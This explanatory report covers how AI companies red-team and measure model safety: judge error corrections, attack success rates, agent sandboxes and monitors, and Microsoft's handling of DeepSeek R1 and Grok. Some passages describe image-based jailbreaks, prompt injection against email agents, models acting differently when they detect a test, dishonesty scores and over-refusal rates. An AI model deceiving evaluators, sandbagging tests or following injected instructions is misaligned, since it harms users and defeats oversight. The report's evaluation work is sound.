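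Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Academic researchers have developed attacks that require full access to a model's internal calculations, but most commercial products don't give outsiders that access, and real attackers rarely need it. One model that accepted text and images usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the instructions appeared in a picture, so a tester who tried only text could have concluded that the model was safe.

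A model's capabilities also affect which tests it needs. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak. A small model may be too weak to understand a disguised instruction, in which case testing it for that attack would waste time. A team that later replaces the small model with a stronger one can't rely on the old results, even if the rest of the product stays the same.

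Some flaws had little to do with AI. In a video-processing application, the testers found an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. Testers who examined only the AI features would have missed the flaw.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that automation cannot replace human testers. AI models can score simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but they are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team turned to specialists. The team also tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 model in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that its refusals carried over surprisingly well even though Microsoft had done the later safety training only in English. They did not assume that the same would be true of languages with much less training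 data.

The team's final lesson is that this work never ends. Red teaming can make attacks take more effort, but a fix can introduce a new weakness, so the team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair. The paper is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence about Microsoft's products, because it describes five cases in detail but does not include how many of the 100 products had serious flaws or how many of those flaws the product teams fixed before launch.

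In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent exercises and research and found little agreement about what counts as red teaming. They accepted that it can be valuable but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The warning applies most clearly to companies that announce red teaming without explaining what the testers tried or found.

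### Microsoft's measurement pipeline

Thousands of test conversations are too many for people to write and read, so Microsoft uses AI models for much of the work. Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, describe an early version of its pipeline, and Microsoft described the same basic design in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Experts define the failure. For violent content, they might write a severity scale from 1 to 10 and count anything rated 7 or above as a defect.
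2. Staff connect the system under test. The pipeline needs only to send it messages and receive its replies, so the system can be a bare model or a finished product.
3. A second model plays a hostile user. It follows templates that experts have written, with blanks for details such as the topic, and holds a conversation with the system.
4. A third model acts as the judge. It reads each conversation, applies the experts' definition, and gives a rating with a written reason.
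5. People rate some of the conversations too. Staff compare these ratings with the judge's and rewrite its instructions where they differ too much.
6. The software divides the number of defects by the number of conversations to get the defect rate.

Once staff are satisfied with the judge, they can run the pipeline again without human raters, for example after changing a filter.

Magooda and colleagues tested their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, on 266 answers that were supposed to rely only on a supplied document. Human raters and GPT-4 both scored how well each answer matched the document, from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores 60% of the time and came within one point 80.5% of the time. The researchers noted that they would also need to know how often people agree with one another before deciding whether this was good enough.

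The pipeline is most useful for comparisons. When Magooda and colleagues ran it on three unnamed models, one reproduced protected song lyrics in 45.8% of the tests and the other two in 17.9%. A gap that large is a good reason to investigate. But the researchers stressed that a defect rate depends on the test set, and that a rate of 0% means only that the system passed those particular tests.

The simulated user is a weak point because it may not behave like a real person. Microsoft has since trained some of its models to write more effective hostile prompts, which helps expose flaws but makes the conversations even less typical of ordinary use. It has also extended the pipeline to speech by transcribing the audio. The transcript omits tone of voice, so the judge could miss a reply that was cruel only because of how it sounded.

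### When the AI judge is wrong

Suppose the phone company's assistant gives a defective answer 1% of the time. The judge catches 90% of the defective answers and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. In a test of 10,000 answers, the results would on average be:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
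| **Total** | **288** | **9,712** | **10,000** |

The judge flags 2.88% of answers as defective, nearly three times the true rate. More than two-thirds of the flagged answers are fine, because the judge wrongly flags 2% of good answers and there are 99 times as many good answers as defective ones.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

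reported rate = (catch rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

With the phone company's numbers, this is (0.90 × 0.01) + (0.02 × 0.99) = 0.0288.

Staff can work backwards from the reported rate if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

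true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the assistant, that is (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%.

In practice, staff have to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample that people have labelled, and for rare defects a small sample leaves too much uncertainty. Suppose people confirm that 500 answers are good, and the judge has wrongly flagged ten of them. The best estimate of its false-alarm rate is 2%, but about 1% to 3.6% is plausible. At 1%, the corrected defect rate would be 2.1%. At 2.88% or above, false alarms alone could account for every answer the judge flagged, and the corrected rate would be zero. Running the judge on another million answers would not narrow the plausible range, because the uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a margin of error that covers both the test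 set and the human-labelled sample.

The judge's error rates can also differ between versions of a product. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers from either version, but it recognises 90% of the good answers from the old version and only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the new answers have an unfamiliar style. The reported score therefore falls by a quarter of a percentage point, and the paper notes that testing more tasks does not remove this kind of error. A team relying on the judge might reject a real improvement, and the same problem could make a more dangerous version look safer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using the judge's error rates on one model to correct another model's score without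 a good reason.

All these corrections assume people know the right answer, but raters can often reasonably disagree, as with the MAI-Image-2 picture of a crying child holding a toy. If a company makes every rater choose one label, it may favour a judge that copies the raters' arbitrary choices. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that a judge selected by common methods performed 34% worse than one selected by a method that allowed for several defensible ratings.

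### What a clean result proves

Suppose the phone company's staff test 2,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%. The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.15%. Over ten million customer conversations, a rate of 0.15% would mean 15,000 failures.

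Dividing three by the number of tests, when none fail, gives roughly the upper limit on the failure rate. Showing with the same confidence that the assistant fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. This is practical for a minor fault that an AI judge can check, but the judge would have to make almost no mistakes. If it missed 10% of failures, the limit from the 2,000 tests would rise from 0.15% to about 0.17%.

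The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real use. Conversations built from a few dozen templates aren't, and attackers don't choose their messages at random. An unusual phrase that makes the assistant reveal an account might never appear in 2,000 random conversations, but thousands of people could use it once somebody posts it online, so a team with a very low defect rate still needs red teamers.

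### How Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2

Microsoft's fullest account of testing covers its image models, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. According to Microsoft, the team tested MAI-Image-1 in five steps.

The first step, with all external filters off, gave the team an idea of the inherent risk. The team then switched on filters that check both the user's request and the finished picture. Another component, which expands a short request into a more detailed one, also reduced the risk.

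In the third step, the team ran Microsoft's own collections of hostile prompts with the filters on. A few of the resulting pictures were mildly worrying or ambiguous, so the team added more detectors. It then tried the improved filters on a public benchmarking platform, where they blocked additional images. The team judged the remaining cases highly ambiguous or not unsafe. The outside benchmark was a valuable check because filters repeatedly adjusted to pass a team's own tests may work well only on those tests.

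In the last step, a child-safety review, the team made the filter more sensitive because the model had added children to scenes unprompted. A filter of this kind typically gives each picture a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 pictures show a child in a worrying situation. The original threshold blocks eight of them and 50 harmless pictures, while a stricter one blocks all ten and 300 harmless pictures. A team might accept blocking 250 more harmless pictures to stop two more worrying ones for child safety, but not for cartoon violence. Microsoft says the heightened risk to children justified the false alarms, but it does not publish how many more harmful pictures the change stopped or how many more harmless ones it blocked.

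MAI-Image-2 started with the same safeguards. By then the team had built a platform to test its own products for weaknesses at a larger scale than people could manage by hand. After reviewing more than 2,000 images by hand, the team rated the risk as low and similar to that of MAI-Image-1, and kept the existing safeguards.

The tests were sensible, and the team changed the product in response to the results. But Microsoft says only that the manual review found "a very small number" of potentially harmful images, which could describe a wide range of rates. Five out of 2,000, for example, would be 0.25%, or 25,000 in every ten million images. Whether that was acceptable would depend on how harmful the images were, and the one Microsoft describes, the crying child, is mild.

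Published failure rates are rare. Microsoft's 2026 chapters on measurement and release give the number of red-team operations and reviews, but no defect rate for any named product. Google says in its progress report that Gemini 3 resists prompt injection better than before, but gives no rate. Magooda and colleagues published exact rates in 2023 but did not name the models. Companies have some reason to be cautious, because a defect rate means little without the test set, and publishing the test set could help attackers. They could still publish the rate with a general description of the test and the judge's error rates. Customers would learn much more from that than from the number of red-team operations.

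### How agents are tested

Testing a chatbot mostly means reading its replies, but an agent also needs something to act on, such as a mailbox, a payment system or a website. Staff can't safely let an untested agent send real emails or spend real money. Google has built a closed environment, or sandbox, that imitates long sequences of online activity and includes current attacks. An agent can make a harmful mistake there without affecting anyone on the public web.

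In early 2026, Google was also introducing "Buddy Agents", automated monitors that record what the tested agent does and check whether it is following the rules while it works. For the browsing agent in Chrome, security researchers write an initial set of attacks and language models produce variations on them. Google prioritizes attacks that could affect many people or do a lot of damage.

Microsoft invited outsiders to attack a simulated email assistant. More than 800 people submitted over 200,000 attack prompts, which Microsoft published as a dataset. These attacks are directly relevant to a product like Copilot Cowork, which reads and sends email. But once developers have trained their defences on a public dataset, a good score on the same prompts is weaker evidence of how the product would handle a new attack.

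An agent's messages may not reveal what it did, so testers also examine its trace, which records each tool it used, the information it received and what it did next. Only the trace would show, for example, that a hotel assistant had paid the same refund twice.

Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 20 independent steps, it completes the task without an error only about 82% of the time. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, and sometimes one mistake causes several more, so a team has to test complete tasks to find the actual success rate.

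In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a free tool that turns a red team's discoveries into repeatable tests for agents. If a tester finds that a certain kind of email can trick the hotel assistant into issuing a refund, engineers can save that attack and run it automatically whenever they change the software, to catch any update that brings the flaw back.

### Are the tests valid?

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Microsoft acknowledges that its researchers have found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in AI judges. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, explain several problems with the most common metric, the attack success rate. This rate is usually the share of harmful goals that attackers achieve, however many tries they need, but people tend to read it as the share of attacks that succeed.

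Comparing the success rates of two attacks can be meaningless if one attack gets more tries than the other. In one published study, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack got 392 tries at each goal and the older one got a single try. An attack that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then asked Llama 2, an older model from Meta, a set of supposedly harmful questions without any special attack. They asked each question 50 times, with a setting that made the replies vary more. For 83% of the questions, their judge marked at least one reply as harmful. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had scored 88%, although the two studies used different judges. Much of the apparent success of specialised attacks may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

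Both rates can be useful to a product team. The failure rate per attempt shows how often an ordinary user might see harmful content by accident. The rate over many attempts is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, since attackers can usually try again. If a company reports a "success rate" without the number of attempts, readers cannot tell which rate it measured.

The test questions can also be wrong. One widely cited set included ten questions meant to elicit answers that break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one question, was borderline for seven, and was plainly allowed for two. A model that answered all ten would get a very poor safety score, mostly for answers that were arguably allowed. These criticisms do not apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because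 a real example is useful whatever the success rate.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Google's staff considered this possibility when they assessed Gemini 4 Argon's weapons knowledge. Suppose an agent falls for 2% of real attacks but recognises half of its tests and resists every attack in those. Its measured failure rate would be 1%, and more tests of the same kind would make the team more confident in the wrong number. A more realistic sandbox gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested, but staff may not know which clues it is using.

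Microsoft's researchers recommend defining the failure precisely, comparing only rates that mean the same thing, checking that the test questions are really harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system. In June 2026, the company released a free tool, ASSERT, that applies some of these recommendations. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, a developer first describes in plain language how an agent should behave. The software turns the description into a detailed list of allowed and forbidden behaviour, which people can correct. It then writes test cases, runs them on the agent and saves a record of each run. An AI judge scores each record and cites the rule and the action behind its verdict, so a developer can check the verdict.

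In Microsoft's example, a travel-planning agent refused too much in 40% of the tests and broke the rules in 60%. These percentages are very rough because there were only five scenarios. The example still shows why the software reports the two problems separately. A single safety score could have led the developer to make the agent stricter, even though it was already refusing reasonable requests.

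Microsoft compared ASSERT with a simpler in-house method on five subjects, including unsafe health advice and flattery. ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour, produced about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting, and were more than four times as good at separating stronger systems from weaker ones. These results suggest that careful definitions lead to better tests, although Microsoft chose both the comparison and the subjects.

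The judges typically agreed with human raters 80–90% of the time, while the human raters agreed with one another about 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but overall agreement is a poor guide when failures are rare. If only 1% of answers are defective, a judge that passes every answer will agree with perfect human raters 99% of the time while missing every defect. To correct a measured defect rate, a team needs to know what share of defective answers the judge catches and what share of good answers it wrongly flags. Microsoft's article gives neither figure.

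Microsoft also acknowledges that ASSERT still produces vague tests from vague descriptions, that simulated conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and that AI judges can be unreliable when a rule is subtle or specialised. Microsoft tells developers not to treat the results as proof of compliance or as a substitute for human review, and says that individual failures are often more useful than the overall score.

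## Who assesses other companies' models and the applications customers build?

The phone company's staff can test their support assistant, but they did not train the model inside it. They rent the model from a cloud company, which may not have trained it either. Microsoft sells other developers' models through Foundry, Amazon through Bedrock, and Google through Model Garden. The model's developer, the cloud company and the customer could each assess the assistant, but each might assume that another has done it.

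### What Microsoft checks before it lists a model

Foundry offers more than 1,900 models. Microsoft sells only a minority of them directly, under its own product terms, including models from OpenAI, Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI. Its staff review directly sold models against the company's responsible AI standards.

All the other models come from partners and community contributors. Microsoft says these are "typically validated by providers themselves". Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* makes the same distinction between the directly sold models, which the company has evaluated, and all others.

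Microsoft runs some partners' models in its own data centres and processes customers' data there, but it may not have assessed those models.

Direct sale also does not mean that a model did well in Microsoft's tests. Microsoft directly sells several xAI models that did worse in its safety tests than the others it sells. The partner category includes both Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, and models that volunteers share on the website Hugging Face, although Anthropic presumably tests far more thoroughly than most volunteers.

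It is harder to say what Amazon and Google check before they list another developer's model. A business using Bedrock or Model Garden would have to ask the cloud company which models its own staff have tested and what they found.

### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, compared with OpenAI's $60. Microsoft added R1 to its catalogue within days. According to unnamed sources in The Verge's *Inside Microsoft’s quick embrace of DeepSeek*, senior leaders, including chief executive Satya Nadella, pushed engineers to test and deploy it in about ten days.

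Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* says R1 underwent "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" but gives no results. Microsoft officials quoted in Foley (2025), *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, described the red teaming as "automated".

Ten days leaves little time to bring in specialists or to repeat the tests after each fix. A program can try thousands of hostile prompts in that time, but Microsoft's own red team argued that automation cannot replace human testers. Reviewers who wanted more time would also have had to delay a project the chief executive wanted quickly.

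Listing R1 may still have made some customers safer. DeepSeek had released the model openly, so businesses could already run it without filters. Foundry's version had content filters on by default, though customers could opt out. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft missed anything by moving so fast.

### Grok

Microsoft also moved quickly to list xAI's Grok 3, announcing its arrival on Foundry on May 19, 2025 (Sambasivam, 2025). In early July, the Grok chatbot posted pro-Hitler messages on X, Musk's social network, and days later xAI released Grok 4.

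Microsoft was more cautious with Grok 4. Warren (2025) reported in The Verge article *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* that Microsoft had red-teamed the model throughout July. One unnamed source called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft prepared a private preview for a handful of customers instead of listing the model for everyone. It declined to give Warren a statement from a named spokesperson.

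Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers in September, after the private preview, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* confirmed. Microsoft said in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* that it had spent a month working with xAI and had run a set of safety tests on the model.

Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), reports that the company found the model "less aligned" than the others it had evaluated and sold directly, which broadly means less likely to behave as intended. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on tests of safety and resistance to jailbreaks. This supports Warren's report that the tests went badly, but does not confirm how bad the early results were.

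Later versions of Grok did little better. In February 2026, Microsoft warned that Grok 4.1 Fast could carry a higher risk of explicit or harmful output than other models on Azure (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). It added a safety prompt (standing instructions to the model) that customers cannot disable. In *Grok 4.3*, Microsoft also rated that model "less safe" than other models it sold directly.

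Microsoft is most candid in *grok-4-20-reasoning*, its entry for another version of Grok. It found that jailbreaks succeeded significantly more often on this model than on others. It requires customers to use safety instructions and its content filter with this version, whereas it had only advised Grok 4 customers to use them. It admits that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks", but the model is on general release. Microsoft has since added a newer version to its public preview programme, according to Argon Systems' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*.

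The Grok 4 case is good evidence that Microsoft's reviewers can slow a launch and limit who gets a model. It also shows that Microsoft will sell a model that is less safe than its others, provided it warns customers and asks them to add safeguards. The company does not explain how unsafe a model must be before it refuses to sell it. Customers need to know whether a model is safe enough for their purpose, and they cannot judge that from a comparison with other models alone.

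### Why the developer's tests are not enough

xAI reached a more favourable conclusion about a related model. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it judged that the model, with its safeguards, presented a low risk of malicious use and loss of control. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company tests for three things before release: potential for abuse, worrying tendencies, and abilities that could serve both good and harmful purposes.

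These findings do not necessarily contradict Microsoft's, because the two companies tested different models and looked for different problems. xAI's refusal test measures whether a model will help with serious crimes, and a model that refuses all such requests could still insult the phone company's customers. Microsoft's concerns about Grok 4.20 included hateful, sexual and violent content.

Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists scores that show how much a model's assessment depends on the choice of test. The model answered none of the requests in the refusal test, but its dishonesty rate on a separate test, MASK, was 47%, or 63% with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The phone company would have good reason to worry about dishonesty, since customers will ask the assistant about prices and contracts.

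### Who is responsible for the phone company's assistant?

Suppose the phone company builds its assistant on a model that Microsoft sells directly. The work would divide roughly as follows:

| Part of the assistant | Model developer | Microsoft | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Tests it before release | Tests it before selling it | Reads the documentation and chooses a suitable model |
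| **Filters** | May train the model to refuse some requests | Builds the filters and sets the defaults | Chooses the settings and checks that they work for its customers |
| **Customer records** | No role | Supplies tools for controlling access | Decides which records the assistant can open, and tests the limits |
| **Final use** | Sets licence terms | Sets a code of conduct | Obeys the law and assesses the complete product |

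If the phone company chose a partner's model instead, Microsoft might not have tested it. If the company hired Microsoft to build the assistant, Microsoft would take on the developer's duties for the application and might put it through a sensitive-use review.

The phone company is almost entirely responsible for managing its worst risk, which is showing one customer another customer's records. Foundry's default filters look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so they would not catch a polite reply containing a stranger's bank details. An extra filter for personal information might detect the bank details, but only the phone company's permission checks can determine whether they belong to the person asking.

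Amazon and Google also leave the assessment of the finished product to the customer.

### Where customers can switch safeguards off

Whether Foundry's content filters are on depends on how the customer runs the model:

- **Microsoft runs the model and charges for use.** The filters are on by default for language models. The customer can turn them off when first setting up the model, or later with a switch on its settings page.
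- **The customer connects to that model through a different programming interface.** The filters are off unless the customer adds them separately.
- **The customer runs the model on rented virtual machines.** The customer has to add the filter service and pay for it separately.

There are good reasons to allow this. A company that moderates abusive posts, for example, needs a model that can read them. But a programmer who changes the interface for an unrelated reason could remove the filters by accident.

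Grok is a partial exception because of the safety prompt on Grok 4.1 and the required filter on Grok 4.20. Microsoft does not explain in the Grok 4.20 entry whether its software enforces the filter requirement or whether it relies on customers to comply.

### Tools for customers

Microsoft's Guided Guardrail Setup recommends safeguards for an agent based on its purpose, its users and the data it can access. Another tool, the Agent Control Specification, lets developers set rules that apply at fixed points, such as before an agent uses a tool or sends a reply. The phone company could use it to block any attempt to access an account other than the logged-in user's. Microsoft notes that whether a permission is dangerous can depend on what the agent has read and what it is trying to do.

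Customers can then test the rules with ASSERT, which also works on products already in use. Customers who want a method rather than software can follow the AWS guide to rating risks. All of these depend on the customer describing the intended use accurately.

### When Microsoft is the customer

The Deployer Chapter of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard applies when Microsoft uses AI applications that other companies built. The chapter covers applications, so it does not appear to govern the sale of a model such as Grok through Foundry.

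Suppose a Microsoft team wants to use another company's tool that summarises job interviews. The chapter has four objectives:

1. **Assess the application.** The team checks whether the use is restricted, in which case it cannot go ahead, or sensitive. A hiring tool could affect someone's life opportunities, so it would probably need a sensitive-use review. The team also studies the developer's documentation and records the intended use and known limits in an internal register.
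2. **Deploy it responsibly.** The team considers how people will really use the tool, including foreseeable misuse. Recruiters might, for instance, read the summary and skip the interview. The team adds safeguards where needed, and records the residual risk and its reasons for proceeding. The people overseeing the tool need training and a way to override or stop it.
3. **Detect and respond to problems.** The team monitors the tool, writes a plan for incidents and, where feasible, works with the developer to fix faults.
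4. **Inform users.** Recruiters learn what the tool is for, where it is unreliable and what safeguards it has.

These rules are sensible, and any business that buys AI software could copy them. But it is hard to tell how well they work, because all four of Microsoft's examples involve its own products, which fall under the Developer Chapter. For instance, Microsoft tried GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, with a few teams before expanding its use, and limited which models engineers could use on more sensitive code. In human resources, advisers review and finalise the replies that Copilot drafts. Microsoft's staff could ask colleagues how those products worked, but with another company's tool they would depend much more on what the developer chose to tell them.

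### Does this division leave gaps?

Cloud companies argue that only the customer knows how it will use a model. One business might use a model to write bedtime stories, and another might use it to answer questions about drug doses. Many customers also would not want Microsoft to inspect their data and plans. The argument is strong for the final use and the data connected to the model, which the customer controls.

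The case for leaving assessment to customers is weaker for the model itself, mainly because customers lack the information and access they would need to assess a model they did not train. In Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, the fields on additional assets and distribution channels contain only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information", though these fields matter little for safety. The lack of a public summary of the training data is more serious, because it leaves customers with only a general description of what the model learned from. For Grok 4 Fast, Microsoft notes that there are no public details on specific risk categories beyond the reported scores.

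Microsoft partly fills the gap by publishing its own safety benchmarks for Grok models. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations. This is reasonable advice for a phone company with engineers and a large budget, but much less realistic for a small hotel, because ruling out even fairly rare failures takes thousands of tests, and someone has to write them and check the judge's grading.

Microsoft warns that Grok 4.20 may produce kinds of harm that Microsoft's content safety service does not cover. Even a careful customer who tests only for the categories in that service will not find them. The customers who most need help therefore have to look for harms outside those categories.

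A customer's tests can also go out of date. Microsoft retires older models, and customers can turn on automatic updates for some models. If the phone company turns them on, a new version could replace the one its staff tested. The company can avoid this by turning off automatic updates and repeating its tests on each new version before switching to it, as long as Microsoft gives it enough notice before retiring the old one.

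## What is written down, and how much of it is published?

The team assessing a product keeps internal records, including an impact assessment, a risk register, test results and approvals. The company then publishes a much shorter document for customers, usually called a card, which explains what the product is for, where it tends to fail and what safeguards it has.

### Microsoft's impact assessment form

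Microsoft (2022) released a public version of its Impact Assessment Template, and Microsoft's *Tools and practices* web page still offered it in March 2026. The form has five parts:

1. **System information.** The team names the authors and reviewers, and lists the release dates, features, countries, languages and intended uses.
2. **Intended uses.** For each use, the team lists the people affected and the possible benefits and harms to each. It also considers which groups might get worse service and how much control people have over the system.
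3. **Adverse impact.** The team records restricted and unsupported uses, known limitations, and the effects of failure and misuse. It also answers three questions about sensitive uses.
4. **Data requirements.** The team describes the data the system needs and whether existing data is suitable.
5. **Summary of impact.** The team gathers the harms in one table with first ideas for reducing them, marks which of 17 goals in the Responsible AI Standard apply, and gets the form signed.

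Teams have to get approval before starting development. They update the form at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before each new release stage.

Microsoft's form makes a team think about harm early, but it is a poor record of a release decision. It has no fields for test results or for the likelihood or severity of a harm. Reviewers who sign it confirm that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise", but not that the remaining risk is acceptable. Microsoft may record that judgment elsewhere.

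The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 42005 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, 2025), covers many of the same topics as Microsoft's form, including intended uses, languages, the complexity of the setting, the people affected and foreseeable misuse. It also has a clause on thresholds for "sensitive uses" and "restricted uses", which are Microsoft's terms. The standard covers the technology in more detail, with separate headings for data quality, algorithms and how the organisation developed the model. Its introduction mentions environmental harm and job losses, which have no fields of their own in Microsoft's form.

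It is unclear which form Microsoft's teams use under the rewritten Standard. Microsoft's newer public template, the *RAI Assessment Template*, is closer to a full record, but it refers to the 2022 Standard and may not be what staff use. On this template, teams rate the likelihood and impact of each threat, link it to a safeguard, and mark the evidence for that safeguard as verified, partially verified or unverified.

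At the end, the team scores the assessment from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, including how well it identified risks and whether it has enough evidence. A total of 20 or more out of 25 counts as "Approved". An assessment that scored 1 for evidence and 5 on the other four dimensions would total 21, so a team could pass with almost no proof that its safeguards work. Requiring a minimum score on each dimension would prevent this.

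### What a completed entry contains

A risk register lists each risk with its safeguards, evidence and the person responsible. The phone company might record its worst risk like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant shows one customer another customer's records |
| People affected | All customers, including those who never use the assistant |
| Inherent risk | Severity 4 × likelihood 3 = 12 |
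| Safeguard | Permission checks limit the assistant to the logged-in user's account |
| Evidence | No leaks in 2,000 random test conversations; red-team report attached |
| Residual risk | Severity 4 × likelihood 1 = 4 |
| Not tested | Requests sent as photographs |
| Owner | Head of customer systems |
| Decision | Release to 5% of customers; approved by the chief risk officer |
| Next review | Before any change of model, or in six months |

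The "Not tested" row may be the most useful to a reviewer, because without it a team can make its evidence look complete by leaving out what it didn't try. The name beside the decision also matters, because staff then know whom to ask if the assistant later leaks a record.

Companies also need an asset registry, which lists the models, versions and data sources in each product. If the phone company learned that one version of a model was easy to jailbreak, its staff could use the registry to find every product that used that version. Microsoft has inventories of its models and services and is developing internal tools to show managers risk assessments, test results and incident data together.

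### A real form from New Zealand

One organisation's completed copy of the Microsoft template is public. In 2024 Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, worked with Microsoft on GovGPT, a pilot chatbot that ran on Azure and answered questions about public services. The agency released its completed template after a freedom-of-information request.

In *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, Whitman, Atkinson and Garland listed only one harm, biased answers, in the final summary. They planned to reduce bias by improving the chatbot's instructions and the government websites it drew on. Elsewhere in the form, they identified other harms, including wrong answers and users tricking the chatbot into producing harmful content. According to the template, they should have copied these into the summary, but they did not.

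Some of their other answers are debatable. They classed the chatbot's setting as simple, although anyone in the country could type anything into it. They also answered "No" to all three sensitive-use questions. But one of the suggested questions on GovGPT's opening page was about what benefits a business owner was entitled to, and someone given a wrong answer could miss out on money. The fairness section still had a placeholder instead of the list of languages, and the sign-off row was blank.

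GovGPT was a small pilot, and the released copy of its form may not have been the final version. A customer completed the form, so it doesn't show how well Microsoft's own staff complete theirs. But it does show that a team can fill in most of a sensible template and still give a reviewer a poor understanding of the risks.

### What the published cards contain

Model cards describe individual models. Amazon also publishes AI Service Cards, which AWS (2024) describes as a single place to find a service's intended uses, limitations and design choices. In 2026, Microsoft began replacing its Transparency Notes with application cards and platform cards, such as the one for its Discovery platform, and had issued 20 by the time of its 2026 report. It retired the note for Microsoft 365 Copilot on February 17, 2026, but still had one for the consumer version of Copilot in August (Microsoft, 2026).

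Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, its email and calendar agent, is long and practical but contains no test scores. It names the models that Cowork uses, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and warns that Microsoft does not validate the custom skills that users write.

| What the Cowork card gives | Risks |
|---|---|
| A numerical result | None |
| A named test but no result | Hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, copying protected material, direct and indirect jailbreaks, unsupported inferences about people, unauthorised actions |
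| A warning or safeguard but no named risk test | Over-reliance, use in decisions about jobs or healthcare, faulty plugins |
| Nothing | Emotional dependence, help with weapons, energy use |

Some of the missing risks matter less than others. An office agent is unlikely to cause emotional dependence, and Anthropic publishes its own documents on the Claude models. The missing results matter more, especially for unauthorised actions. Microsoft tested whether attackers could make Cowork email the wrong people or act without approval, but the card omits how often they succeeded. Microsoft ran these tests with the safeguards on, so they measured only the risk that remained.

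The card is more informative about how the safeguards work. Microsoft writes that the approval system ensures Cowork takes no irreversible action without explicit consent. It also explains that users can select "Don't ask again" for a type of action, and that this choice lasts for the rest of the conversation. The time limit reduces the possible damage, but a manager who selects the option after checking one harmless email could still allow Cowork to send a later one that she never sees.

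Google publishes some test results in its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, which compares the model with the earlier Gemini 3 Flash on automated safety tests. On the test of whether text replies follow Google's content rules, the change was −3.9%. Google says the new model is safer overall, so this presumably means that fewer replies broke the rules. But the figure is an absolute change, and the card's description of the scores gives no starting level. The failure rate could have fallen from 4% to 0.1%, or from 30% to 26.1%, and a customer might accept the lower final rate but not the higher one. The figures also exclude human evaluation and red teaming.

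Some of Google's model cards are incomplete on their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on limitations, acceptable uses and the evaluation approach. This avoids repetition but makes it harder to tell which statements Google has rechecked for the newer model.

In the card for AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, Amazon describes the model's intended uses and main design considerations, and recommends that customers test it on their own content for each use. Amazon reports its tests for severe dangers in a separate evaluation, so a customer would have to read both documents.

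### Training-data summaries

Companies also publish summaries of the data they used to train their models, partly because of new laws in California and the EU. Microsoft has published summaries for models including MAI-Image-1 and Phi-4-Reasoning.

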